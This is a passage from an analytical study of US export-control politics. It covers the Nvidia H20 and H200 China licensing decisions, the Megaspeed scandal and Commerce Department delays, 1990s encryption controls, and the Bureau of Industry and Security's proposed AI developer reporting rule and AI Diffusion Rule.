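The H20 dispute began in April 2025 with a familiar instrument, an is-informed letter. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell to China. The reversal was far less routine, since the bargaining was between a company and the president rather than between departments. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed directly to President Trump, and in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

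Several officials who might have objected had already gone. As The Wire China reported in 2025, Trump fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, in April, and the administration later closed his directorate, which had helped design the Biden controls. In July the State Department closed the office of its technology envoy. Kessler had limited access to Lutnick, and officials drafted that spring's controls on chip-design software without the Bureau's staff. A former State Department official said decisions had become concentrated among a few people, particularly Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI.

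Lutnick and Sacks also disagreed about China's capacity to make chips. In June Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Later that summer Sacks criticized the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

A similar argument ended the other way in 2023, when the White House and the other departments overruled Commerce. The formal procedure was the same in 2025, but the president and the people around him were different. This supports Krasner fairly strongly, but not conclusively. Another president might also have given way, because by 2025 China had shown that it could cut off rare earths, the minerals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

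A Trump administration official gave The Wire China a more charitable reading of the H20 decision. The official argued that the new license requirement was still stricter than the Biden rules, which had left the chip uncontrolled. That argument does not work for the more powerful H200, which those rules had kept out of China.

Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, hours after the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled such chips to China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), seven Democratic senators pointed out the contradiction and asked Lutnick whether any interagency process had preceded the decision and what position each department had taken. The administration may have consulted the departments, but the letter shows that even the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls could not tell whether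 it had.

The government's share of the money was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. By late August 2025 the Bureau had approved some H20 licenses, but the administration had not put the 15 percent into any legal form, so Nvidia could ship those chips without paying. The H200 arrangement gets around the problem by taxing imports. The chips come from Taiwan and must go through an American laboratory before they go to China, and the government charges the 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States.

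Whatever its legal merits, a share of the proceeds rewards the government for every sale with money that officials can see and count. The multitask model suggests that this will weaken the government's interest in denying licenses. A similar share of sales to allies would weaken its interest in any safety condition that slowed those sales.

### Megaspeed and the Jensen Huang affair

Smuggling was a serious problem well before March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over about $510 million in servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then asked Lutnick to pause Nvidia's licenses for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and to have officials visit the buyers in person before renewing any of them (Senate Banking Committee,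 2026).

The scandal broke in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale. US intelligence suspected her of working for the Chinese government. He resigned on November 12, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that the board said input from "senior levels" of the US government had satisfied it that his return posed no security risk.

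Much of the story remains unproven. China denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Press reports differ even on the size of the business, from more than $4 billion in purchases to $12 billion in deals. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not believe that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). At the same hearing, Warren said that the main questions were how Jensen Huang had profited at the country's expense and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

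Warren's question about the government is the one that concerns the Bureau. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that the Bureau began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. Curi and Caputo (2026) write in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers since the fall of 2025 to put the company on the Entity List. When others raised the listing with Kessler, he replied that the decision was the secretary's.

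By law, the decision belongs to a committee chaired by Commerce, with State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury as the other members. Adding a company takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses can appeal to the same higher bodies that hear license disputes. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz 2026) reports that Bessent said on television that Treasury, Defense, State and the US trade representative had favored the listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". The trade representative has no vote. If Treasury took part, it would have formed a majority with Defense and State, with three of the five votes. If it did not, Defense and State would have needed Energy's vote as well. None of these accounts mentions a vote. Commerce was apparently able to hold up the listing because it runs the committee and publishes its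 decisions.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives the fullest account of the delay. It is based on six unnamed people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. In May, in August and on November 5, Trump approved action against suspected smuggling, and Lutnick and Kessler resisted it. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. After Trump decided against him, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

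The Commerce Department finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23, a few hours after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The department's notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips, without finding that any of them had done so.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports, citing former officials, that Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI because cases "died inside Commerce", as one source put it. According to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips sent to China slowed almost to a halt in 2025.

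The department's spokesperson said that Bessent never confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, but would not immediately comment on the other claims in Caputo and Curi's account. The New York Times reported that Kessler stopped the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation told Catalini and Rugaber that Nvidia did not intervene. Lutnick said he had "nothing to hide" and offered to testify in public on December 17, according to The New Indian Express' *'Nothing to hide': US Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify on Nvidia* (2026).

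Most of the accusers are anonymous, and some may hold grudges. Bessent and Lutnick both wanted to be treasury secretary, and have clashed over trade since Bessent got the job. Commerce investigators also normally work with the FBI, since only the Justice Department can prosecute. But some of the evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. Bessent complained on the record, and Curi and Caputo found from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year.

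The governmental-politics model explains the delay fairly well, since Commerce controlled the process and used it to stall. It explains the officials' positions much less well. Bessent had described the H20 restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks, yet he and the trade representative both pressed for the listing. The commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls, was the one who worried about a trade war.

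Krasner would presumably ask how much Trump wanted the listing. Trump approved it in May and had to approve it again in August and November, so he may not have cared about it very much. One official said that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind. If so, some of the delay was not disobedience.

### A rule from Treasury and the White House

On November 15, ten days after Trump's decision, the Bureau announced the rule on remote access and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called this the first policy response to the scandal. The rule runs to 132 pages, and the Commerce Department issued it without the usual period for prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect on November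 19, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Few people could write 132 pages of export law from scratch in ten days, so somebody probably already had a draft and the scandal provided the opportunity to use it.

The Treasury could not have issued the rule, because it rests on powers that the Commerce Department exercises under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relies on a determination by Lutnick that five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Lutnick, whom colleagues accused of blocking chip controls, therefore formally imposed them. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. The Bureau may have done so to give the others credit, or to let Nvidia and Beijing know whom to blame. Commerce's control over issuing the rule gave it much less bargaining power once its inaction had become a scandal.

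The organizational-process model explains this rule better than one might expect. Outsiders wrote the rule, but they built it largely from elements the Bureau already used, including its country groups, its measure of chip power and its test of where a customer has its headquarters. They applied these elements aggressively. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts compute across data centers linked to work as one, and it applies when a data center changes customers long after the original export. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The firm also considers some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

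None of this concerns how anyone trains a model, and the rule removed the export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The Bureau will have to process the new licenses no matter who wrote the requirement, so its staff and routines will affect what the rule achieves.

### Culture, the president, Nvidia or Beijing

Agency culture is the weakest of the main explanations for these decisions. If the former officials are right, the investigators wanted to pursue smugglers and their superiors stopped them. Culture may matter more after superiors block work. The investigators could take their cases to the FBI because smuggling is a crime, and they cared enough to do so. An official whose superiors shelved a safety review would have nowhere similar to take it, because careless training is not in itself a crime that the FBI investigates. The official might also not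 mind much that the review was shelved, since the agency hires people to catch smugglers.

Presidential choice explains the H20 and H200 decisions best. It explains the Megaspeed delay only if Trump was half-hearted or kept changing his mind, which is possible. A president who decides these matters could also take up safety without a department asking. Trump has shown some interest in the subject, and Catalini and Rugaber mention that Jensen Huang visited the White House on September 29 to discuss it. But companies that wanted a safety order withdrawn would then have the same access that helped Nvidia over the H20.

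Nvidia's influence is harder to measure. The senators' letter of December 2025 lists personal lobbying by Jensen Huang and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom, but a favorable decision can follow a donation without being caused by it. Two analysts told The Wire China that when Trump called the H20 "obsolete", he was repeating Nvidia's private talking points. But Nvidia lobbied hard under Biden and lost, and it could not prevent the restriction of April 2025 or the rule of November 2026. Lobbying seems to work when the president already wants a deal and no crisis would make a deal embarrassing.

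A company lobbying against safety requirements might meet less resistance than Nvidia did. People who want to restrict chip sales can point to the Chinese military, and both parties in Congress listen to them. An American AI developer would argue that safety conditions could make the country lose its lead over China. Officials who opposed Nvidia on security grounds could easily take the developer's side.

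Trade talks with China account for much of the timing. In May 2025 the administration restricted chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. That November, as part of a truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement at the Bureau under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

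Safety requirements for American developers would be less exposed to this kind of trade, because Beijing has little reason to offer anything for their removal. Requirements for allied companies would be more exposed, because an allied government negotiating tariffs with Washington could ask for an exemption, and no American department would want to refuse.

These explanations overlap, but the president's preferences probably set the direction, while the trade talks and Commerce's control of the paperwork did more to determine the timing. This is discouraging for a safety goal. The Treasury, State and Defense Departments, the trade representative and intelligence officials all supported the Megaspeed listing, yet it took at least six months and came only after a scandal. A safety goal would start without any of their support. It would have the best chance where it suited a department with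 a vote, as protecting model weights might suit Defense. If Energy wanted an allied company to test its models for dangerous abilities as a condition of buying chips, and Commerce refused, Energy would have five days to appeal and would then need two more votes.

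## How export controls on encryption shaped domestic products

American export controls have changed technology at home before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. Until 2000 the government restricted the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad, and in the 1990s some of the largest software companies gave their American customers the weaker export version too. The controls had the support of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes those much harder to read. AI safety has no such backer among the departments that vote on exports.

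### Why encryption was a munition

After the Second World War, almost all the buyers of encryption equipment were governments. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the State Department therefore licensed it as a munition, like artillery, and kept doing so long after banks and businesses needed it too. Whitfield Diffie helped invent the cryptography that now protects internet commerce, and both he and Landau criticized the controls.

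The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, compares the State Department's export rules with the Commerce Department's. The State Department, which licensed munitions, could take as long as it liked, refuse a license on grounds as general as the national interest, and ignore the fact that foreign companies sold the same product. Exporters could not challenge its decisions in court. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse a license, and had to consider what was available abroad.

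The NSA advised on how each export would affect national security. Companies usually discussed a product with the agency, and often negotiated changes to it, before they applied for a license. The NSA did not control every decision, though. The State Department once delayed approval of encryption for an American bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

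### Forty bits

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on easier export approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. An attacker can try them one after another until the message makes sense. The figures below come from Diffie and Landau, the National Research Council, FreeS/WAN's *DES is Not Secure* and Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The last figure follows from the machine's speed of 92 billion keys a second.

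| Year | Equipment | Time to break a 40-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | One personal computer | About a month |
| 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers in France | 8 days |
| 1996 | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days, or 15 to try every key |
| 1997 | A few hundred idle university machines | 3½ hours |
| 1998 | A special machine that cost under $250,000 | 12 seconds to try every key |

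Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. The MIT computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed roughly 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. An industry group hired seven experts to say how long keys should be. They recommended at least 75 bits for data in 1996 and 90 bits for new systems that had to last 20 years, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). There are about 34 billion times as many 75-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

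The limit was not ideal for the NSA either. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, the agency would have had trouble sorting it, even though it could easily break any one message.

### Weaker products at home

No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy from each other. Netscape offered a boxed version of its web browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but it limited the downloadable version to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. The download was more convenient, and far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

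The reasons were commercial. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, and a second version of a product needed its own marketing, manufacturing and support. Companies also avoided designs that might complicate export licensing. The government claimed control even over software that contained no encryption but let users add their own, and one company told the council that this made it reluctant to design modular products.

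The council concluded that the controls had weakened many products on the American market. The FBI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, told the council that the controls might well have slowed sales of encryption in the United States. The size of the effect is harder to determine because few customers in the early 1990s would pay extra for encryption. If more had, companies would have found it worthwhile to make a domestic version.

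### When a side effect became a policy

A browser with weak encryption in Ohio could be an accident of how companies sell software, so it does not by itself prove mission creep, the spread of a power to new purposes. Critics thought the effect was deliberate. Stephen Walker, who ran a computer security company, told the Senate in 1994 that strict export limits could amount to "a very effective form of internal use control", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). After talking with senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that one purpose of licensing was to monitor and influence the commercial development of encryption, though it did not list weaker domestic products among the aims.

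The evidence of a domestic purpose is much better from 1993 on. That April, the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used a strong 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret, but federal agencies would hold the parts of a key to every chip, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. AT&T had recently announced an encrypted telephone without such access. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), almost all the written comments on the proposal opposed it. The Commerce Department still adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, but few people wanted the chip.

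The Justice Department argued that the government had to act before the market settled on something else, and that even many criminals would use Clipper because it would be common and convenient. Diffie replied that if strong encryption turned out to be a mistake, Congress could still regulate it ten years later, because people replace electronic equipment quickly. He added that a bureaucracy with built-in access to private calls would be harder to remove.

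Clipper was not an export control, but the administration soon used export controls for the same end. In 1995 it proposed easier exports for software with 64-bit keys if an approved party held copies of the keys. In late 1996 it offered companies two years of fairly free exports of 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the government recover keys. In a clear case of mission creep, the administration was using a power meant to protect the collection of foreign intelligence to reward companies for building products that police could wiretap. This shift also seems to have weakened the intelligence agencies' support for the policy. Diffie and Landau write that the agencies became less vocal as the proposals moved toward individual court orders, which were of little use for intercepting foreign traffic in bulk.

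### An agency with two missions

The NSA, which breaks codes, also advised on protecting American communications. This conflict of interest is a separate problem from mission creep. The export limit would have weakened browsers whichever agency recommended it, and a codebreaking agency could give bad advice even on a purely domestic standard.

The record of the NSA's advice is mixed. Before the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own unclassified data in 1977, the NSA recommended changes to IBM's design. The key shrank from 128 bits to 56, which made messages easier to break. But some of the agency's other suggestions appear to have protected the cipher against a method of attack that few people outside the agency knew about, so reading everyone's messages was probably not its only aim.

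The dispute over the Computer Security Act of 1987 was about who should decide such questions. A 1984 directive from President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting "sensitive" information in government computers, even if it was unclassified. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" this directive. EPIC, a privacy group, opposed the agency's role, but the memo is good evidence that security agencies sometimes seek new duties rather than wait for politicians to impose them. In 1986 the White House defined sensitive information so broadly that it could include economic and agricultural data, and commercial database companies feared restrictions on their databases. GAO told Congress in 1987 that an effort to deny advanced products to the Eastern Bloc had spread first to technical information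 and then to a broad range of unclassified data.

Congress wanted a civilian agency in charge of protecting unclassified federal systems. The NSA's director, William Odom, objected that this would duplicate his agency's work, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). A witness from the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department agency that would get the job, saw no conflict, but admitted that the NSA had some skills his agency was unlikely ever to acquire. The Act gave the responsibility to the Bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and made the NSA its technical adviser.

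Two years later the two agencies signed a memorandum that gave some of this authority back. Three people from each agency would review NIST's plans for security techniques before they were made public. If the group could not agree within 60 days, either side could take the matter to the two cabinet secretaries, who could refer it to the president, and NIST could not proceed in the meantime. Socolar (1989) told Congress on GAO's behalf, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, that this seemed to exceed the advisory role in the Act. NIST read the memorandum more narrowly, as covering only new research projects. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment still saw no convincing sign that NIST was leading.

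Congress had transferred the legal responsibility but could not transfer the expertise by law. A safety office at the Bureau of Industry and Security would be similarly weak if only an agency with other interests had people able to check its judgments.

### The case for the controls and the case against

The NSA wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually deprive them of much of what they collected, but much of the foreign traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted, and American software dominated the world market. They thought a few copies of a good program abroad would do little harm. They worried more about strong encryption built into ordinary software that millions of people used without thinking about it. This argument was better than critics often allowed, because it means that a control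 can leak badly and still work. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to some extent.

Critics replied that the most important targets did not need American software. Major powers made their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable, and a survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Companies also complained of lost sales, but estimates of the affected market differed by a factor of more than 100. Officials pointed out that they approved nearly all applications. Companies answered that they never applied when the government had informally told them to expect a refusal. The Bureau's approval rates reveal little today for the same reason.

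The critics' strongest argument was about domestic security. Weak encryption exposed American companies to foreign spies and thieves, and preventing that was supposed to be one of the NSA's missions. Overall, the council judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended looser controls.

### How the controls ended

Part of the pressure came from the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a license. The government had let another applicant export a printed book of source code but not a disk with the same code, which made its position awkward. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code was speech under the First Amendment. Bernstein won in the trial court and again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could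 rehear the case. The government issued new export rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without settling the constitutional question.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, took over the licensing, but State Department staff moved with the work and the Justice Department gained a say in it. At first, the main concessions went to financial institutions and to products that let the government recover keys. If the mission of the department in charge had been decisive, the move to a department that promotes trade should have changed the policy more than this.

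The large changes came in 1998, when the administration freed most 56-bit products from the controls, and in January 2000, when it largely stopped using key length to decide what could be exported. Companies could then sell mass-market products of any strength after a one-time review, though tighter limits remained on sales to foreign governments. The government gave way mostly because of Congress, the market and its own needs as a customer. By then a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, and programmers around the world were sharing source code that no single company controlled. The military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to put strong encryption in it.

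### How far the comparison reaches

| | Encryption software in the 1990s | AI chips | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Free and perfect | Requires an advanced factory | Free and perfect for anyone who has the file |
| Physical supply | Hardly any | Officials can count and seize chips | None, though large models need chips to run |
| Producers | Over 1,000 products, and one programmer could write another | A few designers and factories | A few leading developers, some of whom publish their weights |
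| Aim of the control | To keep foreign messages readable | To slow foreign AI development | Could be denial or safety |

Chips should be much easier to control than encryption software was. The National Research Council noted at the time that officials could control encryption hardware much like traditional munitions, but that a single copy of a program taken abroad could be duplicated without limit. Model weights resemble the software in this respect. A developer that wanted to publish weights could also try Bernstein's argument, which would not help a chip exporter.

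Export controls on chips have not so far weakened domestic products the way controls on encryption did. Microsoft shipped the weak version of its product to everyone, but Nvidia made weaker chips for China and kept selling the full-strength ones at home, probably because American customers want the fastest chips badly enough to make separate versions profitable. But if the Bureau required a security feature in chips for allied data centers, and the feature was cheap and did not slow the chip, Nvidia might find it simpler to put it in every chip. The export rule would then make American products safer, the opposite of what the encryption controls did.

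The conflict between missions would also be milder than it was with encryption. Stronger American encryption directly hampered the NSA's interception of communications. The Bureau has no reason to want American models to be dangerous, so it would be more likely to neglect safety than to work against it.

But the encryption rules influenced Netscape and Microsoft only because both wanted foreign customers. An export order can put similar pressure on a developer that offers its model abroad, as one did in June 2026. It puts no such pressure on a company that trains a model in its own American data center and keeps it there, because that company has no foreign sales to lose.

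## Early attempts to use the Bureau for domestic reporting and allied limits

The government has other ways to request information about a model that never leaves the country. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed requiring American developers to report regularly on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that has little to do with exports. Four months later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions on advanced chips and models in almost every foreign country, including allies. These were the closest the Bureau came to the second goal before 2026, and the Trump administration abandoned both within months.

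### What developers would have had to report

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, told the commerce secretary to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order also covered anyone with a large enough computing cluster.

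The Bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. By September the Commerce Department had initial answers from major developers and compute providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), would have turned this single survey into a continuing duty. Any American company, including its foreign branches, would have had to notify the Bureau if it did either of the following or planned to within six months:

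- train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations; or
- acquire or build a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, and with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

A cluster at the second threshold, running at top speed, would reach the first threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run more slowly, and at 40 percent of top speed the same job would take 29 days. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that nearly every model then in use fell below the first one. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Bureau left those models to a separate survey.

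Companies had to email notices every quarter. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected the training and the weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do something harmful. The Bureau could also ask about other matters.

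The proposal would have required companies to answer questions, but not to run any particular test or meet any safety standard. A developer that had hardly tested its model could have complied by admitting it, and the rule would not have let the Bureau stop the training run. But officials would have known about the run as much as six months in advance. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the duty would have carried civil and criminal penalties, unlike the developers' voluntary promises to share such information.

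### Safety questions with a defense rationale

The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies, partly to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau already used this power to survey defense suppliers. The Bureau gave four reasons for extending the power's use to AI.

| What the Bureau wanted | What it needed to know | What the government might do |
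|---|---|---|
| Advanced models available to defense manufacturers | Who is developing models, and what kind | Stimulate their development |
| Safe and reliable defense products | How developers train and test their models | Decide which models are fit for defense use, or press for safer products |
| Models that hostile actors cannot disable or manipulate | How developers protect their models | Decide which models are secure enough |
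| Readiness for adversaries and non-state groups that use such models | Dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or self-replication | Invest in defenses, or ensure safeguards against theft and misuse |

The first three reasons are mostly about defense readiness, and the first could have justified speeding up AI development. The second mentions accidents that injure or kill people, but mainly as a problem for defense products. Only the fourth describes a danger to the public, from people who might misuse a model rather than from a developer who trained it carelessly.

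The questions reveal a different purpose. The Bureau's industrial surveys normally ask about employment, supply chains, finances and production, but this one would have asked about red-team tests and safeguards. The executive order behind it was also titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Most likely, the White House wanted safety information and the Bureau's lawyers justified collecting it under the statute they had. The press release, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), reflects both purposes. It announces an effort to assess "defense-relevant capabilities" and says the information will be vital for ensuring that the technology meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

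This looks like mission creep, since a power to survey defense suppliers was expanding to cover the safety of commercial models. But Congress had made such uses easier by repeatedly widening the Act's definition of national defense, which now includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure. According to Bullock, presidents of both parties had already used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. The reporting was new in that it would have no end date, whereas earlier surveys under section 705 had mostly produced a single assessment of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994.

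The Bureau used its existing routines for the work, as Allison's organizational-process model would predict. The contact for the proposal was in the office that handles industrial surveys, and the Bureau planned to use a paperwork clearance it already had for these surveys. Estevez presented the plan as a continuation of the Bureau's long history of such surveys. Relying on these routines may have helped the safety goal. The number of defense-industry surveys was one of the Bureau's 12 performance indicators, so staff might have received credit for the work without taking time from license reviews or smuggling cases. However, that credit would not have depended on whether anyone understood the answers.

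### Mostly complaints about paperwork

The largest developers did not object to mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, and careful handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to limit how it used that information.

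Trade associations also focused on the burden. The software industry's SIIA (2024) accepted that the Bureau's expertise in export controls was an important reason to give it the job, but said that quarterly reports would disrupt companies' operations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead. The Bureau had estimated that the work would take all companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one employee's time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be small compared with the effort of training a frontier model.

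The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted the Bureau to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the Act was an emergency law and AI was not an emergency, and that indefinite reporting would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he complained that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on American businesses. No court decided whether such use was lawful. Bullock thinks the objection is respectable as policy but legally weak, because section 705 is broadly worded and does not forbid continuing surveys.

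Groups concerned about AI risk wanted the Bureau to do more. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the process and its aim. Chaudhry's (2024) *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended fuller reports on red-team tests, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* made a similar suggestion about staff and outside evaluators. Without such channels, the Bureau would have learned about a company's safety practices mostly from the company itself, the kind of dependence that worried Selznick.

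### The order disappears

Bullock expected some version of the rule to last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further. The title of the replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), reflects the change in priorities.

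The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or an earlier executive order that delegated the Act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department. The Bureau was no longer instructed to ask about safety, but it probably still had the legal power to do so.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule came from the effort to contain China. In 2024 officials increasingly feared that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to The Wire China, they rushed out a complex framework for chip sales worldwide. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

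It divided the world roughly as follows. The last column covers the unpublished weights of the most advanced "closed" models.

| Where the buyer is based | Advanced chips | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit, after a simple certification | No license needed in most cases |
| About 120 other countries | A national limit, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers | Presumption of denial |
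| China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The number of countries in the middle group comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, and the details come from the rule's text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, and a government that gave the United States certain assurances could have its limit doubled. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the doubled limit equaled about 100,000 of the advanced chips of the day, so the ordinary limit was about 50,000.

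Exceptions loosened these limits. A single buyer could get about 1,700 chips a year without a license. A company that won approval for its data centers in one country could install about 40,000 chips there at the start of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, none of which counted toward the national limit. The rule was thus more an incentive to buy compute through companies that the Bureau had vetted than a cap on the world's supply.

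American and allied companies could also apply for an approval that covered many countries. Companies with this approval had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in the United States and the 18 favored countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

### Protection against theft and diversion

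To win approval, a data center had to meet detailed security requirements. An accredited outside assessor had to certify its computer security every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and cut ties with Chinese military and intelligence bodies. Twice a year, it had to report how many chips it had and where they were.

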